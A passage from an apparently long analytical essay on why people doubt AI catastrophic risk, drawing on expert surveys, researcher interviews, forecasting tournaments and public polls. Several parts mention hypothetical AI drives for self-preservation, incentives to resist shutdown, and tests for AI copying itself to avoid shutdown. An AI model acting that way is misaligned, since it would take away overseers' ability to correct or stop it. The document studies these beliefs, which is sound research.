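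Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates, and sorted them using Yampolskiy's taxonomy. "AGI" here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement | Agree, all | Academics, mean | Industry, mean | Safety researchers, mean |
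|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 3.29 | 3.21 | 4.29 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
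| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Since 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone who has heard estimates of 90% and thinks the right figure is 5% can consistently hold both views, so it would be wrong to count these people as denying the danger.

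Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think it would have no goals of its own, we could always turn it off, and the risks were overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect it to have a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to be concerned. The clusters also corresponded to when, if ever, people wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement that we can always turn AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who thought nobody should ever build it rated the statement 1.8.

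This pattern could arise because people who want AGI talk themselves into believing that it will have a working off switch. But it could also arise from honest reasoning, since someone who already believes in the off switch has less reason to delay AGI. It also fits motivated reasoning by people who dislike AGI and want a reason to forbid it.

#### Knowing the terms

Respondents also rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. In Field's table, 63% had either never heard of it or *only* heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The abstract is therefore wrong to state that only 21% had heard of it, since 21% is the share who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount. Most of these experts knew next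 to nothing about a basic concept in AI safety, though we can't tell how many had never come across the term.

People who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but this correlation is weak. He also suggests that some skepticism comes more from not having read the research than from disagreeing with it.

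In the much larger AI Impacts survey of 2023, people who had hardly thought about AI safety gave the same median chance of catastrophe as everyone else. Medians are crude, and thinking about a subject isn't the same as reading about it, but this is still a problem for the idea that ignorance explains much of the doubt. If it did, people who haven't read about AI safety should generally be less worried. Half of Field's respondents also expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, so many of them seem to have had the idea without knowing the term.

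Doubt could instead cause the ignorance. A researcher who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to read about how to control it. Someone who finds the subject frightening might also avoid it, and the two would look the same in the data.

The third possibility is that worried people become safety researchers and learn the terms at work. The survey gives this some support. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Only about twenty respondents knew the term, so the 15% is three people. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29, so none of them can have agreed. If all seven were among the twenty, three of the other thirteen agreed, or 23%. Chance could well explain the remaining gap between 23% and 41%.

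Selection into the field therefore probably explains a good part of the link, though the rest could be ignorance, avoidance or well-founded lack of interest. The concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with some technical concepts in machine learning, so anyone who attributes the skeptics' views to gaps in their knowledge could say the same about the concerned respondents.

#### The reading trial

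Field also tried to change people's minds, which is a more direct test of whether ignorance causes doubt. He randomly assigned respondents to one of four short readings and asked them to rate the nine statements again afterwards. Three of the readings were warnings:

- an excerpt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals
- an essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, which is mostly about technologies other than AI
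- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of what might happen in the near future

The fourth reading, a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, served as a baseline because it didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

After reading the excerpts, people agreed slightly less that AI risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned, but neither change was statistically clear. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field suggests that people may be defensive and find it hard to change their beliefs.

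The trial was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. A comparison of two groups' final answers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were at least about one point on the five-point scale. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would help, but not nearly enough to detect the quarter-point effect that Hoes and Gilardi found among the public. A few pages are also unlikely to change the views of someone who has worked on machine learning for years, whether or not they are defensive.

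Some of the comments are more revealing than the ratings. Asked what was most implausible or problematic about the reading, one respondent objected to extrapolating from a graph, for the fairly good reason that Moore's law extended far enough would predict impossibly small transistors. Another complained that the United States was copying Europe's "incredibly stupid" restrictions on AI while enemy nations overtook it. This respondent answered a question about a warning by attacking regulation, much as someone with solution aversion would. But this is only one comment, and the question did invite complaints about anything "problematic".

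### Industry and academia

If financial interest makes people deny AI risk, people in the AI industry should deny it more than academics do. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 versus 3.27). With groups of only 14 and 57 people, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.7 points, so industry could be a full point more dismissive than academia or nearly half a point less. A survey would need around 250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points.

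The other answers don't fit the pattern that a financial motive would predict either. Industry respondents disagreed more strongly than academics that safety work wastes time, and they were slightly less confident that we can always turn AIs off. Field writes that 36 of them preferred rapid development, which must mean 36%, or five people.

Working in industry is also a poor measure of financial interest. Industry includes engineers at companies that a ban on superintelligence would barely affect, while a professor may consult for an AI company or hope to join one. AI Impacts found in 2023 that the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% both among people in industry and among people in academia.

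Opinions differ modestly when money is more directly at stake. In the UCL survey, 25% of researchers in industry thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public (Tech Brew, 2025). Academics sided with the public. Still, three-quarters of the industry researchers did not choose the answer that would best suit their employers.

A financial motive should also make people in industry more willing to accept the capability claim. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more skeptical than the people at leading AI companies that AI could set off explosive growth in its own abilities. This fits the financial explanation, but the people at the companies may have seen systems that the academics hadn't,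 or have joined because they already expected such growth.

### What the public believes, fears and wants

The public is more worried about AI than researchers are, but expects it to progress more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey on when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate forecasting records), 2030 among experts, and 2037 among the public.

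People worry about AI even though they expect it to progress slowly. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans in October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). 63% thought it likely that AI would escape human control, so at least one in ten expected a loss of control but not the end of humanity. "Somewhat likely" has no fixed probability, and some people may use it for anything they can imagine happening. But these polls give little sign that most people cope with the danger by denying it.

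It is harder to say what people want done. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. So at least about one in six wanted the government to do this but did not think AI was developing too fast.

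Support for stronger measures depends on how pollsters describe them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the same month, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of voters backed a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until there are guardrails and to ban superintelligence. These results may be compatible, since a conditional pause sounds much milder than a stop. NDTV cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83% favoured "regulating or slowing" AI, but that category covers both people who want labels on AI-generated images and people who want to halt the laboratories.

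#### How far the three claims go together

No published poll appears to report how many people hold each combination of views on all three claims, for example expecting powerful AI soon, considering it dangerous and still opposing regulation. Existing polls give only partial answers, such as a link between worrying about losing control of AI and wanting stricter rules.

In *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of Americans to study what predicts support for regulating AI. People who saw more risk were more likely to support slowing AI or banning some of it, as were people who trusted the government, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Two people who are equally afraid of AI can therefore disagree about a ban without either being biased, because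 only one of them expects the government to run it well. To find solution aversion, we would need to know whether distrusting the government makes people see less danger.

In the UCL survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks, according to Tech Brew. Someone who expects powerful AI and is excited by it can be harder to persuade of the danger than someone who has never thought about it.

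A small survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 also found that agreement varied from claim to claim. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 47% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within two years, and 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Just under 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, which may describe the same survey, reports that more than half supported slowing or stopping development, so the lower figure may exclude people who wanted to stop it altogether.

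### Party, gender and income

Ortutay and Sanders report that both Republicans and Democrats in the United States are concerned about AI, even though President Trump has opposed slowing its development. If party loyalty determined people's views, Republicans should by now be noticeably less worried than Democrats about the pace of AI. Few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, so the parties may not yet have clear positions for their supporters to adopt.

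Men and women differ more clearly. Magistro, Alvarez and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023 and, according to Caltech, found women more skeptical of AI than men. "Skeptical" here means doubtful about the technology, which is nearly the opposite of being an AI risk skeptic. The researchers attribute part of the gap to women's attitudes to risk and part to their exposure to it. A person who stands to lose more from a technology has a good reason to want less of it, even if this could also be called self-interest. In the AI Impacts survey, women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so women who work in AI don't seem to simply expect the worst.

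Differences by income are less well documented and would be hard to interpret. A well-paid lawyer may own shares that rise in value with AI but have a job that AI threatens, so she could gain or lose financially overall. Income would be more informative if surveys also asked about assets and occupation.

In a November 2026 poll of 1,800 adults in Russia, 59% thought that fears of losing control of AI were justified, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*. The figure was 49% for people under 30 and 68% for those over 60. Older people generally have fewer years of work and life left to lose, so self-interest doesn't obviously explain why they are more worried.

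### What a link between interest and opinion can show

Even a large, well-measured gap in concern about AI between industry and academia wouldn't show that money had changed anyone's mind, because people may choose jobs that fit the views they already hold. Suppose a hundred people finish doctorates in machine learning, and fifty of them are worried about AI. Thirty of the unworried take jobs at AI companies, along with ten of the worried. Three-quarters of the company employees are now unworried, compared with a third of the others, though nobody has changed their opinion. The same sorting would make safety organisations look biased in the other direction.

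If a survey found no difference between academics' and engineers' views of AI risk, that would not rule out motivated reasoning in either group. Both have spent years learning to build AI and may dislike the thought that it could be dangerous. If that motive affected both groups equally, it would not produce a difference between them.

Surveys are more useful as evidence against exaggerated claims about motives. Anyone who says that people in AI worry about extinction only because they are paid to has to explain why researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave it a 5% chance. If researchers deny the danger to protect their work, it is unclear why 77% of Field's respondents thought researchers should be concerned about it. Researchers could test whether a job changes people's beliefs by comparing those who are hired with applicants who were narrowly turned down, since the two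 groups would have started with similar views but only one would have the salary.

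## Interviews, long debates and researchers' own accounts

Surveys record people's answers but not how they respond when someone argues with them. The best evidence on that comes from about a hundred interviews with AI researchers and an eight-week debate. A few researchers have also described how they changed their minds.

### Gates's interviews in 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI. The interviews predate ChatGPT, which came out that November. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of the researchers came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates found the other five through recommendations. The researchers' average age was about 31, and 38 were PhD students.

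Gates guessed that fewer than 5% of the conference researchers replied to the invitation. It offered payment and didn't mention AI safety, so researchers who find AI risk upsetting had no particular reason to decline. But the sample probably overrepresents friendly people with spare time.

Gates's interviews with researchers, described in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, each lasted 40 to 60 minutes and included arguments that advanced AI is risky. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Engineers find it hard to translate wishes like these into a mathematical goal. The shutdown argument was that such systems will have an incentive to stop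 people from switching them off or limiting them, which is also dangerous.

*Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that the researchers were fairly evenly split on both arguments. Those who rejected the alignment argument often said that engineers would solve such problems during normal AI development or catch them in testing. Others said that nobody would give an AI system a goal with such dangerous consequences, that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, or that humans have alignment problems too. Those who rejected the shutdown argument most often said that designers would avoid creating the incentive, or that humans or other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen researchers were more worried about misuse, which is also part of the danger claim, and eleven thought other risks to humanity were worse.

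Most of these objections assume that somebody will deal with the problem in time. Many researchers thought that AI companies, governments or society in general were handling it or would do so. This belief is convenient for someone who wants to carry on working without guilt, but people also reasonably trust others to make most technology safe, as airline passengers do when they board a plane.

About three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build advanced AI, and a third of those thought it might take less than fifty years. Excluding those who gave a very wide range, none of the researchers who worked on language expected it within fifty years, although ChatGPT was only months away. This is the opposite of what a financial motive would produce, since researchers gain when others expect great things of their field. A more likely explanation is that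 they saw language systems make mistakes every day. The sample of 97 can't have included many language researchers, so chance may also have played a part.

Researchers who doubted that anyone would ever build advanced AI were less likely to accept the arguments that it would be dangerous. Those doubts are no reason to reject the arguments, which are about what such systems would do if they existed. But few people think hard about the dangers of a machine they never expect to see, so a person can come to reject the arguments without wanting to.

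#### How many changed their minds

Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. The share for the whole group is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 had changed their minds, the share would be 25%.

Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures don't show how far their beliefs moved or in which direction. Some may have answered to please an interviewer who had been pleasant and clearly cared about the subject.

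The transcripts are better evidence that people were open to argument. At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers called the alignment argument valid, and 58 called it invalid. Only 95 responded to the argument, so at least 18 said both. Of the 30 who said at some point that advanced AI would never arrive, nine also estimated when it might. Shermohammed and Gates checked four of these cases and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests they had reconsidered. One person classified most of the answers and knew what the project was about, so the counts are approximate.

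Of the 55 who at some point accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. If AI researchers in general were determined to deny the danger, so many probably wouldn't have accepted an argument for it when they first heard it. In Field's later trial, short readings barely changed experts' views. Conversation may work better because the listener can raise an objection and get a reply, but Gates's study had no comparison group.

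### The tournament before the debate

The researchers Gates interviewed thought about the question for an hour at most, but participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had months. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast a range of catastrophic risks. Hadshar describes a four-stage process in which the forecasters discussed their estimates and were rewarded for sharing persuasive arguments as well as for making accurate predictions.

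The AI experts gave a much higher probability than the superforecasters that AI would cause human extinction this century, and neither group persuaded the other much. Yet they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and may not have had enough time to absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

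### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree carry out together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in 2025.

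The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, referred by the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The organizers chose participants for their strong disagreement, so the groups don't represent forecasters or AI researchers in general.

| | Concerned group, median | Skeptical group, median |
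|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 31 | 80 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final estimate | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 40% | 30% |

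The groups gave the often-quoted estimates of 20% and 0.12% after eight weeks. The gap between them was wider at the start, and it narrowed almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate.

The concerned group's odds of a catastrophe went from 1:3 to 1:4, and the skeptics' from 1:999 to about 1:830. Moving from the skeptics' final estimate to the concerned group's would require evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Reader A found a laboratory's warning three times as likely if the danger was real as if it wasn't. A typical skeptic would need nearly five independent warnings of that strength to reach the concerned group's estimate.

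Part of the gap comes from the definition of "existential catastrophe". Here it meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems made every decision but kept eight billion people comfortable would not count. AI Impacts' surveys would count it if the loss of power was permanent and severe, so the two sets of estimates can't be compared directly.

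#### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues first considered Alexander's suggestion that the groups hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, and found moderate evidence against it. Most participants put in at least 25 hours, and each group could summarize the other's case well. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, which was that many things must go right for humanity to avoid extinction.

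Differences in short-term expectations didn't explain much either. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. For example, a worried person whose estimate is 25% might find a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new estimates average 25%, as they must if she is consistent.

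One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the skeptics worry more, while its absence would make the concerned group worry less, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points.

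Other questions could push the groups further apart if the answers mattered a great deal to one side and little to the other. The concerned group expected to learn most from questions about alignment research, and the skeptics from questions about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. If alignment research went badly, for example, the concerned group might become more worried while the skeptics barely changed their views, and this could happen without motivated reasoning on either side. Many popular topics of debate, including AI's near-term effect on the economy, were poor cruxes.

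These written predictions may be more useful than the small change in the participants' estimates. Reader C's estimate could fall but never rise, and one way to detect this was to ask him in advance what would change his mind. The participants have now answered that question. If METR finds the dangerous abilities and a skeptic stays at 0.12%, or finds nothing by 2030 and a worried expert stays at 20%, that person will need to explain why their estimate didn't change.

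Long-term expectations explained much more. Both groups thought AI would almost certainly surpass humans at most cognitive work this century, so the skeptics mostly accepted the capability claim. They were also only somewhat less worried about the next thousand years, though the 30% and 40% in the table cover a wider set of outcomes, including AI halving the human population or leaving people with very poor lives. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, a little over 2% would fall before 2100. Their 0.12% estimate for that period is far lower because they expected the worst outcomes to be rarer or to come later.

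Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups had different worldviews. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. It also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics distrusted as a way to predict the future. The skeptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Engagious's focus groups likewise found a real incident more persuasive than warnings from executives.

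#### Signs of motive in the debate

Many of the skeptics found their own estimates worryingly high, although a frightened person might put the danger off to a date such as 2450, when everyone he knows will be dead. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". This skeptic seems to have accepted most of the policy claim, so neither a wish for comfort nor a dislike of regulation explains his low estimate well.

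Some readers of the Institute's summary suspected the concerned group of bias instead. One asked whether its members also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects, or only when they are attached to the idea. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the past. On that view, the group's long arguments would be a requirement of its position rather than a sign of bias.

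A reader also argued that the groups had unequal motives. If people who work on AI safety are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by raising a risk estimate from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters may also have a stake if they owe their reputation to trusting precedent over dramatic stories.

For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. This could reflect group loyalty, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. They list motives among the possible reasons the groups converged so little, but they didn't vary anyone's motives, so the study can't show how much motives mattered.

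### What happens in other adversarial collaborations

Scientists rarely change their minds completely in an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave an answer that Isch and colleagues coded as "complicated". Philip Tetlock is also one of the researchers who conducted the AI study.

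Nobody said the results favoured their opponent more than themselves, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. This looks like motivated reasoning, as Isch and colleagues acknowledge. But scholars who lost may have been less willing to answer, and everyone who did answer came from a project that was published or close to publication. The results were also often mixed. One arbiter, who had overseen several projects, had never seen anyone change their mind entirely but added that "the results so far have not warranted that".

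So the small movement in the AI debate was fairly normal. There was less reason to expect movement there than in most of these projects, where the opponents ran new experiments together. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so the AI participants had only arguments and one another's forecasts. One advantage of the AI study is that it recorded estimates before and after the debate instead of relying on people's memory of whether they had changed their minds.

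### Whose forecasts of AI progress did better

Some of the tournament's questions about AI now have answers. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI test results that later occurred.

Things with a 10% chance do happen, and results on different AI tests tend to rise together, so several misses may amount to one large mistake. It was still an embarrassing mistake for people who assumed that the world changes slowly, though experts underestimated progress too. Superforecasters don't seem to have clung to their slow expectations. In the Institute's spring 2026 survey, they predicted that AI would manage long software tasks sooner than experts predicted.

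Recording people's expectations accurately is also difficult. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute described its regular panel of AI experts. A reader objected that one result presented people's answers as probabilities when the question hadn't asked for any, and the Institute changed its wording.

The two sides would still dispute the extinction estimates even if one of them had predicted AI's progress perfectly. The skeptics in the 2023 debate already gave a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2100. If catastrophe requires such AI, becoming certain that it will arrive would raise their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. By the same calculation, the concerned group's estimate would be about 23%. Nearly all of the gap comes from disagreement about how dangerous such AI would be, which a test of AI's abilities in mathematics or programming does little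 to settle.

If powerful AI arrives in 2030 rather than 2090, it also has sixty more years before 2100 to cause a catastrophe, and society has less time to prepare. A skeptic surprised by how fast AI is progressing should therefore raise his estimate of the risk somewhat, but how much depends on why he thought the danger was small. If he was relying on slow progress, he should raise it a lot. If he thinks killing every human would be difficult even for a very capable AI, a test score gives him little reason to change it.

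Most of the cruxes will have answers in 2030. The Institute leaves open how much to trust the more accurate group's estimate for 2100 at that point. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a few years, and nobody has a comparable record on forecasts seventy years out.

### Researchers on their own change of mind

Bengio has given the most detailed account by a leading AI researcher of changing his mind about AI risk. He read Stuart Russell's book on the dangers of advanced AI before it came out in 2019. He understood the argument intellectually but hadn't digested what it meant for him and his career. He still felt good about his work and was "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe.

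When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, it began to impress him. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now put it at 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. Over the following winter and spring he became worried, read more about AI safety and signed a letter calling for more caution about the most powerful systems. He writes that he has a small grandchild whom he loves very much, and that some days he wishes he could brush these thoughts away.

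Bengio thinks his self-image made the danger hard to face, but new evidence could also explain his change of mind. In 2019 he accepted that losing control of superhuman AI would be dangerous but thought such AI was a long way off. Later evidence suggested that it was close, which could have changed the mind of an honest person with no career to protect. If his self-image had been strong enough to stop him from seeing the danger, it should have had at least as strong an effect in 2023, when the danger seemed nearer and more directly connected to his own work. His self-image may have delayed his change of mind, but his account can't show by how much.

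Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern neural-network research, left Google in May 2023. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. When the article seemed to suggest that he had left to criticize Google, he replied that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and that Google had acted very responsibly.

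Bengio also had to correct the press. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeated a BBC story that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never told the BBC or anyone else that. He had said the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their identity around doing something useful. His undisputed accounts also differ slightly in emphasis. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, while in his own essay he writes that he started by looking for mistakes.

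#### People who became less worried

Researchers who became less worried get less attention. In the 2023 debate, six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them credited increased attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public, rather than the skeptics' arguments. That attention began growing after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more powerful model, in March of that year.

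These three could have been as sure as before that uncontrolled AI would be deadly, but more hopeful that society would control it. That hope may also have been wishful thinking, since worried people have reason to welcome news that help is coming. If we suspect that Bengio's earlier reassurance was wishful, we should be equally suspicious of theirs.

#### Why such accounts are weak evidence

People can usually tell that a thought is painful, but they have much more trouble telling whether the pain changed their beliefs. In Kunda's account, motivated reasoners think they are being objective. The bias would probably stop influencing their beliefs if they could see it.

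People who have changed their minds also explain their old beliefs from the standpoint of their new ones. Someone who now finds the danger obvious might say that he once couldn't bear to think about it, which is more flattering than saying he didn't think very hard. Someone who stopped worrying might say that he had picked up the worry from anxious friends. Each account makes the current belief look like the result of clear thinking, and either could be true.

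Journalists also mostly interview people who have changed their minds. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Hinton, but he remained unworried. He had as much to be proud of as they did, so pride alone doesn't explain why they stopped dismissing the danger and he didn't.

Bengio's essay is still good evidence that at least one leading researcher found the danger painful to think about. In it, he asks people on both sides, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. Some employees of AI companies have given up money in order to speak, and such sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than essays are, but even sincere people can be wrong about why they used to believe something.

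### Resignation

People can also stop thinking about a danger without denying it. In *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) set out to study denial but mostly found resignation. They interviewed a convenience sample of 13 people from fields such as finance, technology and public administration. Each person read one of three invented scenarios, in which an AI system discriminated against people, leaked personal data or caused a blackout, and later read a newspaper headline on the same topic. None of the scenarios involved extinction.

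Meier and colleagues found that people partly recognized the risks of AI but put them to the back of their minds, because they saw no alternative to AI or felt they had no control over it. "Why expend the effort?" one person asked. The researchers had expected people to deny the risks because they were optimistic or attracted by AI's benefits.

The participants also rated eight statements from 1 to 10 before and after reading the scenario. Average agreement that AI is good for humanity fell from 4.67 to 3.33, and support for stricter regulation rose from 8.25 to 9.42. Meier and colleagues report significant changes on four statements, but not on the statement that AI poses no real threat to humanity. All the scenarios were negative and there was no comparison group, so some people may have given the answers the researchers seemed to want. The reported averages also fit 12 people better than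 13.

It isn't clear that the study measured bias. Meier and colleagues count it as optimism bias when a participant says that AI will mostly benefit his work and isn't a significant risk, but he may be right about his own job. They also attribute some participants' anxiety about AI to confirmation bias. Because both calm and anxious responses can count as biased, the study gives no way to tell which participants are unbiased.

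Resignation and disbelief call for different responses. More evidence of danger might persuade someone who doubts the danger claim, but a resigned person already accepts it and may only feel more helpless. The interviewees strongly supported regulation, so they didn't oppose the policy claim either, but they didn't expect anything they did to make a difference. Many of Gates's researchers also left the problem to others, but they did so because they trusted those others to solve it.

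Resignation may be realistic, since an ordinary person has almost no influence over AI companies. It can also be convenient, because believing that nothing can be done relieves people of any duty to act. Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have built the technology anyway offers the same relief to people who had far more influence. Researchers could try to separate realism from convenience by offering resigned people an easy action with a good chance of working, such as a short call to an undecided legislator. People who were only being realistic should be willing to make the call, while those who needed a reason not to act would probably find another one.

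## What objectors argue in print and on air

Some people explain in articles, books and interviews why they dismiss warnings about AI. Readers can work out from these explanations which of the three claims each person disputes, and whether that person's reasons changed as AI systems improved.

### Arguments on one podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, all but two they couldn't obtain. Fridman interviews scientists, executives and writers, often for two or three hours. Language models summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

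The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. They then searched each pair for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
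|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% |
| Present or past fact | 39% | 19% |
| Value | 17% | 11% |
| Definition | 5% | 4% |

The guests cited many facts but disagreed about relatively few of them. Forecasts made up only about a tenth of their premises but a quarter of their root disagreements. Values seldom divided them, understandably, since hardly anyone argues that human extinction would be acceptable. Rosenberg and colleagues also found in their eight-week debate that long-term expectations mattered more than expectations about the next few years.

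None of this shows whether the guests' reasoning was motivated, and Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why people argue as they do. People can be expected to disagree most about forecasts and causes, where evidence is thin, whether their reasoning is honest or motivated.

Compared with academics, podcast guests in technical industry jobs reached fewer pessimistic conclusions, and industry leaders reached more optimistic ones. We would expect this if financial motives influenced their conclusions. But the comparison covers every AI topic on the podcast, including education and medicine, and optimists may be more likely to go into industry.

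#### LeCun and Yampolskiy

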